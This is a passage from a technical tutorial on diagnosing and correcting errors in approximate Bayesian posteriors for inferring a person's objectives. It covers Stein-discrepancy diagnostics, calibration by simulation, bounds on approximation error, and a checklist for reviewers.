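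Their alternative, an approximate kernel Stein discrepancy, uses many more equations. For any smooth function g(θ) that keeps g(θ)π(θ) at zero at both ends, the posterior average of g(θ)u(θ) + g′(θ) is zero. Setting g = u gives the curvature identity. The kernel method uses a formula over pairs of samples to compute the largest violation across a large family of functions. The curvature diagnostic can miss a posterior that is wrong only in its finer shape, whereas a theorem for the kernel method shows that, under certain conditions, the discrepancy goes to zero only if the samples converge on the right posterior. The kernel method requires nearly independent samples, and its computing time grows with the square of their number. It was still faster than the curvature diagnostic in these examples because it used fewer samples.

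Kang and colleagues found that effective sample size, the usual measure of MCMC quality, can favour the worst setting of an inexact method:

- For double MH on a grid of 900 binary pixels, effective sample size was highest with one inner update. That setting put 9% of the posterior in each tail where the reference method put 5%. The kernel diagnostic required at least three updates and the curvature diagnostic at least four, and with four the tails were correct.
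- For double MH on a simulated network of 30 people, the two diagnostics required at least two and four updates. Effective sample size also pointed to four, so all the measures broadly agreed.
- For a model of takeover bids, the normaliser is an infinite sum, which a common shortcut cuts off after a few terms, much as a robot might sample too few alternatives. Effective sample size was highest when the sum stopped at three. The estimated median of one coefficient was then 0.45, against 0.31 for the reference method, and 47% of the posterior lay in what should have been the top 5%. Both diagnostics required the sum to run to at least nine.

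The bell-curve method that Haran and colleagues tried on the marriage network scored 956 on the curvature diagnostic, far above the threshold of 11.34. They point out that the diagnostics don't measure the error in a particular quantity, such as the probability that a preference is reversed. The number of equations also grows quickly with the number of parameters. With 78 parameters there are 3,081 equations, and the covariance matrix needed to combine them was too large to estimate reliably.

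Robot tasks with two to four weights are small enough for these methods. But neither diagnostic works for the two-hypothesis cup problem, because a list of hypotheses has no slopes. The diagnostics can also give a false alarm if θ has hard limits and the posterior concentrates at one of them. The simulator also needs to cover all the plausible trajectories, or the diagnostic will compare the samples with the wrong slopes.

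### Widening a posterior that is too narrow

If a method fails and a better one takes too long, a researcher may be able to correct its intervals. Cai and colleagues use simulated people to learn the correction:

1. Draw many values of θ from the prior, simulate data from each and run the approximate inference.
2. Score how many posterior standard deviations each true θ lies above or below its posterior mean, as in the SBC check, and compute the standard deviation of the scores.
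3. Run the approximate inference on the real data and stretch its samples around their mean by this factor.

If the average score isn't zero, the researcher can also shift the samples by that average times the posterior standard deviation. A variant is to search for the factor that makes, say, 90% intervals contain the true value 90% of the time.

In the earlier test with a posterior three times too narrow, the corrected 95% intervals contained the truth 95.1% of the time. Cai and colleagues then tried a fast variational approximation on a standard problem about the effects of coaching in eight schools. The factor for the overall effect was 2.48, and the corrected 95% intervals contained the truth 95.8% of the time.

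In the schools problem, the accurate posterior was only about twice as wide as the approximate one. The approximate intervals had to be stretched by a larger factor, 2.48, because the approximate posterior's centre was also wrong, by an amount that varied from one data set to the next. If the two sources of error are independent, this factor implies that the centre was typically off by √(2.48² − 2²), or about 1.5, standard deviations of the approximate posterior. Stretching gave the intervals the right coverage on average, but left them in the wrong places and wider than exact inference would have made them.

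The method assumes that the model is correct and that one factor suits all data sets. The second assumption is doubtful for Laplace approximations of people's values, which are much less accurate for people who always choose the same way. The factor should also be learned from the same number of demonstrations as the real data contain. A bias in the posterior's centre stays roughly constant as more demonstrations narrow the posterior, so a factor learned from three demonstrations would be too small for 300.

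Cai and colleagues correct one quantity at a time. In the politeness example, where the mean-field approximation ignores a correlation of −0.9, each weight's standard deviation must be multiplied by 2.3. Applying this correction to both weights gives their sum and their difference a variance of 2.0 each, but the correct values are 0.2 for the sum and 3.8 for the difference. A researcher who cares about the trade-off between politeness and length should therefore calibrate the difference directly, whose standard deviation needs a factor of 3.2.

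Cai and colleagues show that the correction fails, even when the inference is exact, if step 1 draws θ from the posterior to simulate people similar to the real one. With a prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and one measurement of 1 with the same amount of noise, the correct posterior has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.71, but the procedure changes these to 0.75 and 0.61. The simulated values centre on 0.5, and inference from their data pulls the estimates back towards the prior mean of 0, to an average of 0.25. This pull is a correct effect of the prior, but the procedure reverses it as if it were an error. *Posterior SBC* avoids this problem by including the real data in the second inference as well. Cai and colleagues expect drawing θ from the posterior to work approximately without this change in models with many groups, where the posterior draws for the groups resemble draws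 from a well-estimated prior.

### When more computation is unaffordable

Knowing the direction of an error can be enough to support a conclusion, even without correcting the error. The max approximation gives "horizontal" a probability of 83% after one level cup at β = 1. Since the approximation understates the probability of narrow objectives such as "horizontal", the exact probability should be higher, and a researcher can report 83% as a lower limit. If the approximation had favoured "vertical" instead, the direction of its error would not support that conclusion.

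A limit on the size of the error is more informative. In the cup problem, the max approximation lowers the log-odds of "horizontal" by at most 1.61 per demonstration. If 40 demonstrations at β = 0.5 give computed log-odds of −13, the exact value could be anywhere from −13 to +52, and is typically +28. An accurate report would say that the calculation doesn't determine which objective the person has, even though the program gives "vertical" a probability of 99.9998%. Making the posterior two or three times wider would not come close to covering an error this large.

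### A procedure for a reviewer

A reviewer can work through these steps in order and stop when the evidence is strong enough for the decision at stake:

1. Find the likelihood in the code and run the constant check. If the result changes, ask for the missing normaliser before considering anything else.
2. Ask for the main result at twice the computing budget. If it drifts, ask for further doublings until the drift is too small to affect the conclusion. Accept an extrapolated result only for sampling error and only if each doubling roughly halves the drift.
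3. If the program processes independent data in batches, ask for the result in two other orders.
4. If θ has only a few continuous weights and long simulations are feasible, ask for the curvature or kernel diagnostic. Otherwise, ask for posterior SBC on the quantity that the conclusion depends on, with the log-likelihood as a second test quantity.
5. If neither is affordable, compare the max approximation with averaged sampling, and treat agreement as weak evidence.
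6. If a test fails, check whether the error pushes against the reported conclusion. If it does, the authors can keep the conclusion and report the computed probability as a limit.
7. If the error favours the conclusion, ask for a better algorithm or for intervals recalibrated with the same number of demonstrations. If the authors can provide neither, they should withdraw the conclusion.
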